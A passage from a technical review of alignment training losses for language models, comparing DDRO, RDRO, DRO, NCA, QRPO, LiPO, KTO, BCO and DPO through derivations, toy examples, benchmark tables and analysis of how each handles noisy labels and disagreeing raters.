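|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 73.6% | 42.8% | 58.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.1% | 49.3% | 57.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 73.4% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 7B | 66.4% | 51.1% | 52.8% |

Higuchi and Suzuki write that KTO "slightly outperforms" DDRO here, but the difference is 14 or 15 points on every model. In a separate test on preference pairs, DDRO scored 4 to 8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, even though it did not use the pairing.

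### A ratio with a ceiling

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the log-sigmoid changes DDRO's objective, so the proof of consistency no longer applies to the version that people can train. Their method, RDRO, instead estimates $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the last column of the table of approval rates. Since $p^+$ makes up a share $\alpha$ (they write $\alpha$ for $t$) of the reference model's distribution, this ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. It is zero for an answer that nobody approves.

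The policy's version of the ratio is $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whose logarithm is the familiar log ratio. The loss needs nothing else:

$$\ell = \begin{cases}(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{\rho_\theta}) - \rho_\theta & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{\rho_\theta}) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

In RDRO, a good answer's loss is smallest at $\rho_\theta = \log(1/\alpha)$. Past that point the gradient reverses and lowers the answer's probability, which never happens to a good answer in KTO or BCO. At $\alpha = 0.39$, a good answer should become at most 2.6 times as likely as under the reference model, and a 200-token answer reaches that limit when each token becomes only about half a percent more likely. RDRO therefore needs no KL penalty, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

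Both methods have a proof that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but DDRO's bound also divides by the square of the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any approved answer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so the bound is too large to be informative with any realistic amount of data. RDRO's proof removes this factor, but its guarantee is still weak for long texts because it bounds the squared difference between two probabilities, which is negligible when both are around $10^{-60}$, even for a bad policy.

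The experiments don't quite meet the assumptions of either proof. UltraFeedback's answers came from other models, not from the reference models in these tests. A constant approval rate is also unrealistic, since a model can write well and code badly. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest estimating $\alpha$ separately for each prompt. When they varied the single $\alpha$, RDRO beat DDRO at every value they tried on one data set and matched it on the other.

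These two data sets were UF-G and MIX-14K. UF-G contains the UltraFeedback labels that Higuchi and Suzuki had used, with one answer per prompt. MIX-14K consists of preference pairs split into single labels. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. DPO trained on the original pairs.

| Data | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
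|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| MIX-14K | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

RDRO's advantage over DDRO is small on UF-G and absent on MIX-14K. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the split pairs are easier to learn from because every prompt has both a good and a bad answer, and that this hides differences between methods. DPO was well ahead on both Qwen models but behind on both Llama models.

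The evidence that RDRO is more stable is also mixed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, RDRO had larger gradients than KTO or the stabilised DDRO, though they didn't explode as they did with the original DDRO. DDRO moved the log ratios of good and bad answers much further from zero than RDRO did. Takahashi and colleagues argue that staying near the reference model is the better measure of stability. That is reasonable, but a loss with a built-in cap should do well on that measure.

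KTO ranks very differently across these papers. It beat BCO and DDRO by wide margins when Higuchi and Suzuki ran it at the recommended learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, with BCO at $10^{-6}$ and DDRO at $5\times10^{-7}$. It mostly trailed BCO in tests by Jung and colleagues and never clearly beat RDRO in tests by Takahashi and colleagues, but both groups ran KTO at a tenth of that rate or less. The models and baselines also differ, so the learning rate may not fully explain the difference. These results don't establish that either classification or density ratios improve on KTO. Testing that would require tuning each method separately on the same models.

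## Fitting the policy to scores and ranked lists

Turning a five-point rating into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as Jung and colleagues did for BCO, loses the difference between a mediocre answer and a terrible one. Other losses use the score itself, or the order of several answers to the same prompt. People rarely score answers in bulk, so in most of the experiments below, another model did the scoring. A learned scorer is a reward model, even if a paper doesn't call it one, and the policy can learn its mistakes just as it can in RLHF. Unlike in RLHF, though, the scorer doesn't have to run inside the training loop.

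### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond and colleagues designed Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for data in which each record is a prompt, one answer and a number. The number can be a rating, or simply 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$r(x,y) - V(x) = \tau\,\rho^*(x,y), \qquad V(x) = \tau\log Z(x)$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. In the toy case with $\tau = 1$, $V$ is 0.027, which is exactly the gap between each answer's reward and its log ratio under the best policy. DRO turns the equation into a loss by squaring whatever error remains:

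$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V_\varphi(x) - \tau\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The true $V(x)$ is unknown, so a second network $V_\varphi$ predicts it from the prompt. Both networks train on the same loss. At the start every log ratio is zero, so the value network learns the average score of each prompt's answers. In the toy case, this average is −0.3 when answers are sampled from the reference model. As the policy improves, the best prediction rises to 0.027. Training also moves each answer's log ratio towards a target. If the log ratio overshoots the target, training lowers it, even if the answer's score is high.

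The value has to differ between prompts. It is 0.027 on the first toy prompt and 0.865 on the second, where the reference model was already good. With a single value, at least one of the prompts would have targets that no policy can meet.

PPO also subtracts a predicted value from the reward, but only to reduce noise. It samples answers from the policy itself, and the gradient of the log-probability averages zero over the policy's own distribution because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves the average update unchanged. DRO's answers come from a fixed data set, where the gradient generally doesn't average zero, so an error in the value changes the average update. With $\tau = 1$, a value that is too low by 0.5 adds half of the ordinary imitation gradient, which pushes the policy to copy the data set regardless of quality. A value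 that is too high pushes the policy away from the data, including the good answers.

### What the uniqueness theorem needs

Richemond and colleagues prove that only the best policy and the true $V$ together bring the loss to zero, so the two networks can train independently and still reach that solution. The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the answers that can appear in the data are exactly those the reference model could write. If the equation holds for all of these answers, the policy must be the reference model scaled by the exponentiated reward, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one then fixes $V$.

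Without that coverage, the guarantee fails. Suppose the data for the toy prompt never contain C, the worst answer. Setting $V = 1$ gives a target log ratio of 0 for A and −1 for B. The policy then reaches zero loss by keeping A at 0.2 and lowering B to 0.11, which raises C from 0.5 to 0.69.

Real data sets contain a tiny fraction of the possible answers, and in the setting that motivated DRO they contain only one per prompt. A sufficiently flexible value network could then memorise each answer's score and bring the loss to zero while the policy stayed identical to the reference model. DRO can learn from such data only if the value network is forced to give similar prompts similar values. The network then learns, for example, the usual score for a coding question, and training fits the policy to the difference between that and each answer's actual score.

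With two scored answers to the same prompt, the value network is unnecessary because $V(x)$ cancels. The loss then compares the difference in scores with the difference in log ratios. Replacing the difference in scores with a record of which answer won gives the IPO loss. Richemond and colleagues also tried a version for single answers that replaces the value network with a variance computed across the batch. This version could beat the SFT model but did worse than full DRO.

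### DRO against KTO

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO treats the normaliser $Z(x)$ as constant across the prompts in a batch, which they say biases it towards suboptimal policies. KTO does use one reference point for the whole microbatch. But a wrong baseline does less direct damage in KTO, where it only changes how soon the updates shrink, than in DRO, where it shifts the target and can reverse the direction of an update. The objection shows that KTO won't in general reach the RLHF optimum, but people may still like its answers.

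They compared the two methods on UltraFeedback, using T5 policies with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. T5 is a family of encoder-decoder models, in which one network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. PaLM 2, a Google model, judged answers to 5,000 test prompts.

| Win rate | T5-L, 770M | T5-XL, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against SFT | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against SFT | 67.5% | 78.2% |
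| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO's lead over KTO is well outside the reported variation of about one point, but some of it may come from having better information. DRO trained on the scores, while KTO received only labels. Richemond and colleagues labeled an answer desirable if its score was above the average of its minibatch, so the same mediocre answer could be desirable in one batch and undesirable in the next.

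KTO's settings are another concern. Richemond and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$, and 5.0 worked best, far above the 0.01 to 1 that KTO's designers recommend. At 5.0, the push on an answer nearly vanishes once its log ratio is 1.2 from the reference point. Because the best value was at the edge of the search and so far from the usual range, something else, perhaps the learning rate, was probably wrong for KTO. Richemond and colleagues chose the value using the smaller model and reused it for the larger one.

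A test within DRO gives cleaner evidence for a baseline that varies by prompt. After 10,000 training steps, DRO beat the SFT model 76.6% of the time with a varying baseline and 72.1% with a single value for the whole batch. It also needed a separate value network, as the win rate fell to 55.5% when the policy's own network predicted the values. Counting the reference model, DRO therefore uses three networks, one fewer than PPO and one more than DPO.

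The experiments show that DRO can train a small model without collapse, and that a learned baseline helped in that setting. They are weak evidence about current chat models, which are far larger and mostly have no separate encoder. The trained models were also so poor that the judge often had to choose between two bad answers. In one published sample, the 3-billion-parameter DRO model lists "Cat 5" and "Category 5" as different types of Ethernet cable. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers few tasks and only small models.

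### Noise contrastive alignment

If a prompt has several scored answers, they can supply the baseline. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, with scores from GPT-4. DPO users normally keep the best answer and one other, and discard the other two and all the scores. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, that use every answer and its score.

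Both losses turn the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

A small $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the best answer. With $\alpha = 1$ and one copy each of the toy answers A, B and C, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

InfoNCA imagines that one of the $K$ answers came from the best policy and the others from the reference model, and asks which one it was. Given the scores, the right probabilities are the weights $w_i$. The policy's guess uses its implied rewards $\hat r_i = \beta\rho_\theta(x,y_i)$, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

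$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_i w_i \log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

With two answers and $\alpha$ close to zero, this is the DPO loss. Like DPO, it depends only on differences between answers, so training can make the best answer much less likely without penalty, as long as it makes the others even less likely.

NCA asks a question about each answer by itself, namely whether it came from the best policy or from the reference model. Its loss is

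$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_i \Big[\,w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big]$$

The first term raises $\hat r_i$ and the second lowers it. They balance at $\hat r_i = \log(K w_i)$, which for the toy answers gives 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. The best of $K$ answers has a weight of at least $1/K$, so its target is never below zero. At the minimum of the loss, NCA therefore keeps the best answer's probability from falling, but that probability can still fall during training.

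These targets equal each reward minus 0.31, but the true baseline is 0.027. NCA in effect estimates $Z(x)$ by averaging $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the available answers, which works if they are a large sample from the reference model. A sample with one copy each of A, B and C gives A more weight than the reference model does. UltraFeedback has only four answers per prompt, written by various other models.

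Chen and colleagues trained a finetuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In the table, the last column comes from human judges, and GPT-4 judged the rest.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Preferred to standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | 85.2% | |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.9% | |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best answer against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
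| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

GPT-4 had also assigned the training scores, so its verdicts partly measure how well each model learned GPT-4's preferences. The human judges preferred both new methods to standard DPO, but they liked DPO with three pairs per prompt about as much as the new methods. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more answers per prompt, which DPO can also do.

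The two kinds of loss differed more on reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for hard reasoning problems, and averaged the scores on eight tests of maths, coding and reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.5 before training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. The larger Mixtral-8×7B went from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and to 57.9 with NCA. DPO made the preferred answers less likely, while NCA made them more likely, which matters more in maths because the preferred answer is often the correct one.

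Part of NCA's 11-point gain on the smaller model may come from imitating good answers, a benefit that plain SFT would also have provided. Before this training, Chen and colleagues had run SFT on UltraInteract's preferred answers for the larger model but not for the smaller one, and NCA added only 1.6 points to the larger model.

### Quantile rewards

The value network is the awkward part of DRO, and *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025), as its title indicates, tries to do without it. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) keeps DRO's squared error but changes the reward so that the normaliser is known in advance.

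Matrenok and colleagues begin by noticing that $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. Estimating this average by sampling is hard at $\beta = 0.1$, because an answer whose reward is 1 higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so rare, very good answers dominate. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, they calculate that a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

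Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that beats 90% of them gets 0.9. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

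and the loss needs no value network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the baseline $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77. The answer at 0.9 has a target log ratio of 1.3, so it should become 3.7 times as likely as before. A median answer should become about 15 times less likely. Only the top 23% of the reference model's answers gain probability.

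The formula is exact only for continuous rewards. In the toy case, A, B and C have quantiles of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the true normaliser is 2.04, but the formula gives 1.72. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, there are only two quantiles, and the normaliser depends on how often users approve of the reference model's answers to that prompt, so the baseline is unknown again. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for rewards with few possible values, but it has to estimate the normaliser from samples.

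QRPO also needs a scorer that can grade new answers, since it ranks each training answer among the reference model's. Matrenok and colleagues used the learned reward model ArmoRM for chat, and the share of test cases passed for LeetCode programming problems. Before training, the reference model generates between 1 and 20 answers per prompt and the scorer grades them. For the main chat results, the researchers used one reference answer per prompt in the Magpie-Air data set and three in UltraFeedback. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so it shows whether the training answer beat the reference model's but not by how much.

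Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method to find good settings, far more than most papers in this area report. SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides an answer's log-probability by its length and drops the reference model. REBEL fits differences in log ratios to differences in scores. The first four columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last is the share of LeetCode test cases the Llama model passed.

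| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was at or near the top in every test, though the margins were often small. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO, which had no open implementation, and KTO, which had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier tests. So the results don't show whether QRPO beats the other methods that train on single answers.

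They also found that models trained on ArmoRM's scores were less biased towards long answers than models trained on preferences derived from the same scores. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist that bias, and converting its scores to wins and losses seems to remove some of the correction.

The best chat results came at values of $\beta$ as low as 0.0003. An absolute target prevents a good answer from losing probability only if the target is above zero, and at this setting that is true for only about the top 0.25% of the reference model's answers. Almost every training answer therefore becomes less likely, and the policy improves only because the probability happens to move to better answers outside the data. Matrenok and colleagues saw such runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, and they advise against settings this low for models that must handle many tasks.

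### Ranked lists

A ranking has no scores, only an order. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the answer's hidden score:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

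For the toy answers, with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the rater picks A first with probability 0.67 and then prefers B to C with probability 0.73. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.49, and the reverse order 0.02. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change these probabilities, so $Z(x)$ cancels, as it does for pairs. Training uses the policy's implied rewards as the scores and minimises the negative logarithm of the observed ranking's probability. An untrained policy gives each of the six possible orders a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79. The best policy has a loss of 0.72 on the order A, B, C.

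In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) borrowed a wider range of losses from methods for ranking search results. They point out that Plackett-Luce treats a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order of the second list hardly matters. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, applies DPO's curve to every pair in the list and weights each pair. The weight grows with the gap in quality between the two answers and with the gap between their positions in the policy's current ranking, and positions near the top count most. If the policy already ranks both lists correctly, the pair of top and bottom answers gets about 50 times more weight in the first list than in the second.

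In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and labeled them with an 11-billion-parameter reward model, 14 times the size of the policy. The reward model compared every pair of answers, and each answer's label is its average chance of winning. The table gives win rates against the SFT target, with PaLM 2 as the judge, on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. The 95% intervals are about ±1 point.

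| Loss | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy on each label | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax over the list | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| SLiC, all pairs | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all the pairs, so modelling the whole ranking gave no advantage by itself. LiPO-λ's lead is clear on Anthropic-HH but within the margin of error on TL;DR. Human raters comparing summaries from the three methods were more favourable to LiPO-λ, picking its summaries 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO's and 16% for Plackett-Luce's.

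The failure of the two losses in the top rows suggests that a loss on single scores needs a baseline, because neither loss subtracts one. The squared-error loss is DRO without $V(x)$. Since the labels average 0.5 and $\beta$ was 0.05, it pushes a typical answer from the reference model toward a log ratio of 10, which would make the answer 22,000 times as likely. The cross-entropy loss lacks BCO's shift. The rows therefore don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that scores for single answers are not enough and that preference information is critical.

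The softmax row also looks worse than it should, because Liu and colleagues used the labels divided by their sum as weights. Among eight answers, the best can then get at most 23% of the weight. InfoNCA, which has the same form and beat DPO in the tests by Chen and colleagues, has a parameter $\alpha$ that lets a developer concentrate the weight much more.

Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment with human rankings and no reward model, using 2,600 OpenAssistant prompts with three ranked answers each. A ranking of three always produces labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so the labels used by LiPO-λ didn't reflect how far apart the answers were. LiPO-λ still had the highest win rate, at 27.1%, compared with 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for Plackett-Luce. But the test set had only 155 prompts, so the 1.6-point lead over DPO amounts to two or three answers.

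## What each loss assumes about people, and what it does when they disagree

Each loss uses a click, a score or a choice to update the policy, so each assumes something about what people's feedback means. In the table, the Plackett-Luce model represents the losses that train on ranked lists.

| Loss | Feedback | Reference point | Curve | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Preference pairs | The other answer for the reward model, the expected score for PPO | $\log\sigma$, then PPO's clipped ratio | Choices follow Bradley-Terry, with one set of hidden scores for everybody |
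| DPO | Preference pairs | The rejected answer | $\log\sigma$ | The same as RLHF |
| IPO | Preference pairs | The rejected answer plus a fixed margin | Squared error | No hidden scores; only the chance of winning a comparison matters |
| KTO | Labels | Average log ratio of mismatched answers | $\sigma$, S-shaped | People judge an answer against what the model usually writes, and care less about differences far from that level |
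| BCO | Labels | Midpoint between the average good and bad answer | $\log\sigma$ | The chance of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of a hidden score, with one threshold for all prompts |
| DRO | Scores | A learned value for each prompt | Squared error | Everyone uses the scale in the same way, and errors average out |
| Plackett-Luce | Rankings | The answers not yet ranked | Log of a softmax | A rater picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on |

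Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that Bradley-Terry assumes people are perfectly rational and their preferences never form a cycle or depend on context. IPO avoids these assumptions, but like DPO it can go wrong if the reference model differs from the model that wrote the answers. The two models differ whenever a developer downloads somebody else's preference data.

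None of the seven losses takes into account who gave the feedback, so training treats feedback from many users as if it came from one person who is sometimes inconsistent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) lists RLHF, DPO and KTO among the methods that ignore disagreement between users.

### Seven thumbs-up and three thumbs-down

Suppose ten people judge the same answer and seven approve. Write $u$ for $\beta(\rho_\theta - z_0)$, the answer's scaled distance from KTO's reference point. With both weights at 1, KTO's average loss is

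$$0.7\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + 0.3\,\sigma(u) = 0.7 - 0.4\,\sigma(u)$$

This is linear in $\sigma(u)$, so the loss has no minimum at any finite $u$. Raising $u$ always lowers the loss, although the gradient shrinks as the sigmoid flattens. If 51 out of 100 people approved of an answer, KTO would push $u$ in the same direction as if all 100 had approved, but with a gradient one-fiftieth as large. The split changes the size of the gradient but doesn't set a value of $u$ at which the gradient reaches zero.

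BCO's cross-entropy does have a finite optimum. With seven approvals and three complaints, the loss $-0.7\log\sigma(r) - 0.3\log\sigma(-r)$ is smallest when $\sigma(r) = 0.7$, which puts the implied reward, measured from BCO's shift, at $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$. Above that level, the three complaints push the reward down more than the seven approvals push it up. DRO's squared error fits the mean rating, so if a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the prompt's value plus $\tau$ times the log ratio settles at 0.7.

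| Share who approve | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, equal weights: net push | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| KTO, $\lambda_U = 2.25$: net push | −0.63 | −0.30 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy: final implied reward | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 | No limit |
| Squared error: fitted score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

The net push is the weighted share of approvals minus the weighted share of disapprovals. It changes sign when the approval rate equals $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$, which is 50% with equal weights. Setting $\lambda_U$ to 2.25, the loss aversion Tversky and Kahneman measured, and keeping $\lambda_D$ at 1 moves the threshold to 69%. The answer that seven of ten people like then becomes only slightly more likely, and one that six of ten like becomes less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says KTO should give a thumbs-down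 a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists default weights of 1 for both.

KTO's rule for unbalanced data also moves the threshold. If a developer chooses the weights so that desirable and undesirable labels count equally in total, the threshold becomes the overall approval rate of the data. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, it is 83%, or 77% at the other end of the recommended range. An answer that three quarters of its readers liked would lose probability in either case. Judging answers relative to overall approval in this way may be sensible if users click thumbs-up generously.

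Probabilities also have to sum to one, so the answers to a prompt can't all become more likely together. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, which start out equally likely, are labelled equally often, and have approval rates of 90%, 70% and 60%. All three get an upward push under equal weights, but the first update raises only the first answer's probability, because the other two are below the average approval rate of 73%. At $\beta = 0.1$, training settles when the three probabilities are about 57%, 29% and 14%, in proportion to their net pushes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. So competition between answers can stop a probability from rising further, even though KTO's loss has no stopping point for a single answer. If most people dislike an answer, though, KTO keeps lowering its probability towards zero.

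The same constraint can make BCO's target impossible to meet. At $\beta = 0.1$, an implied reward of 0.85 requires a log ratio of 8.5, which makes the answer about 4,800 times as likely as it was under the reference model. No answer can become that much more likely if its reference probability was above 0.02%. Long answers start far below that level, but a one-word reply may start above it.

### Accidental clicks and hard examples

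Ethayarajh and colleagues give three theoretical results in favour of KTO. The first is that an example has less effect on the model's update the further it is from the reference point, which limits the damage from wrong labels.

If a user accidentally hits thumbs-down on an excellent answer that training has raised to 40 above the reference point, with $\beta = 0.1$, the label's push is 0.018 under KTO, about 7% of the maximum of 0.25. Under cross-entropy it is 0.982. A correct thumbs-up on the same answer gets a push of 0.018 under either loss, so cancelling the mistake takes one correct label under KTO and about 55 under cross-entropy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the same contrast for a small classifier, showing that KTO's updates shrink when the classifier is confident while cross-entropy's don't.

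Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give a more general reason to expect robustness. They call a loss symmetric if its values at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to the same constant. The S-shaped curve in KTO has this property and DPO's curve doesn't. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the average symmetric loss becomes

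$$(1-2\varepsilon)\times\text{clean loss} + \text{constant}$$

Flipping 20% of labels makes the loss 60% as steep but leaves its minimum in the same place. For the ten raters, recorded approval falls from 70% to 62%, and KTO's net push falls from 0.40 to 0.24 but is still upwards. Cross-entropy's target falls from 0.85 to 0.49 and also keeps the right sign here, so the symmetric loss should help most when the policy can't fit every answer separately.

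Nishimori and colleagues apply the curve to preference pairs. They prove that one-sided errors, such as those of a rater who always favours GPT-4's answers, do no more harm than random ones, because swapping the two answers in a pair turns one kind of error into the other. That proof doesn't apply to single labels, because there is no second answer to swap. If 30% of approvals are recorded as disapprovals and no disapprovals are recorded as approvals, an answer that 70% of people like has a recorded approval rate of 49%, and KTO makes the model less likely to give it.

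The same fading can make KTO underfit. If a correct proof is in a style that the policy has learned to avoid, its log ratio might be 40 below the reference point, and its thumbs-up would also have only 7% of full strength. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 restores it to 96%, but does the same for accidental clicks, because KTO can't distinguish wrong labels from hard examples.

The loss doesn't protect against wrong labels at the start of training either, when every example gets full weight. If most of the early labels on some kind of answer are wrong, the policy learns the mistake, and the loss then gives the correct labels little weight, as it would outliers.

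Label noise hurts DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it compared got worse as more of the preferences in a safety data set were flipped, up to 30%, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with DPO for two passes was as good as a copy trained on clean labels when few labels were flipped, but its win rate against that copy fell to 34.5% at the highest noise level. These figures are a reason to look for alternatives to DPO's curve, but they aren't evidence that KTO's curve would do better.

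### A 60–40 split

The second result concerns people who disagree about the same two answers. Let a share $p$, more than half, prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, while everyone else prefers $b$. DPO's loss is smallest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_\theta(b|x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)}$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that if the reference model favours $b$ strongly enough, DPO's best policy still favours $b$, against the majority. They prove that KTO's update always makes $a$ more likely relative to $b$ if the weights are equal.

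With $p = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$, and reference probabilities of 0.01 for $a$ and 0.99 for $b$, the majority's preference multiplies the odds of $a$ by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 58:99, so $b$ still has a probability of 63%, though small changes to the set-up reverse the outcome.

| Majority for $a$ | $\beta$ | Reference probability of $a$ | DPO's best probability of $a$ |
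|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 62% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 57% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |

RLHF gives the same result as DPO here. A reward model trained on the same choices scores $a$ higher by $\log 1.5$, and the best policy under the RLHF objective with the same $\beta$ is the one in the table. The KL penalty for leaving the reference model outweighs a narrow majority, as it is meant to. A developer who dislikes the result can lower $\beta$.

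The comparison with KTO is also uneven because it is between DPO's final policy and the direction of KTO's updates. When training starts from the reference model, DPO's updates also make $a$ relatively more likely. If training continued forever, KTO's updates would give $a$ all the probability, since they never change direction. But developers usually train for only one or a few passes, and the proof doesn't establish that $a$ becomes more likely than $b$ in that time.

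KTO's guarantee holds when the weights are equal, which turns off loss aversion, but it can fail at $\lambda_U = 2.25$, the level that Tversky and Kahneman measured. At that setting, both answers get a downward push, $-0.30$ for $a$ and $-0.95$ for $b$. Because $b$ has nearly all the probability, a small change in the odds hardly affects its log-probability but changes that of $a$ almost one for one. The push on $a$ therefore has the larger effect, and the first update moves the policy away from the majority's choice.

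Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO handles intransitive feedback better in the worst case. But their theorem covers only two answers, which can't form a cycle, so it is about contradictory preferences rather than intransitive ones. In a cycle like the one Higuchi and Suzuki used against DPO, each answer wins half its comparisons, so once the pairs are split into labels, KTO has no net push on any answer.

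It is not obvious what a policy should do when people prefer $a$ to $b$ by 60–40. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that people's choices directly reveal an ideal model. The odds that people choose $a$ over $b$ are the ideal model's odds raised to a power $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, a 60–40 split means that the ideal model writes $a$ 60% of the time, regardless of the reference model. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it writes $a$ 69% of the time. For the same votes, the RLHF objective gives $a$ a probability of 37%, and KTO pushes it towards 100%.

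### Equal preferences, unequal satisfaction

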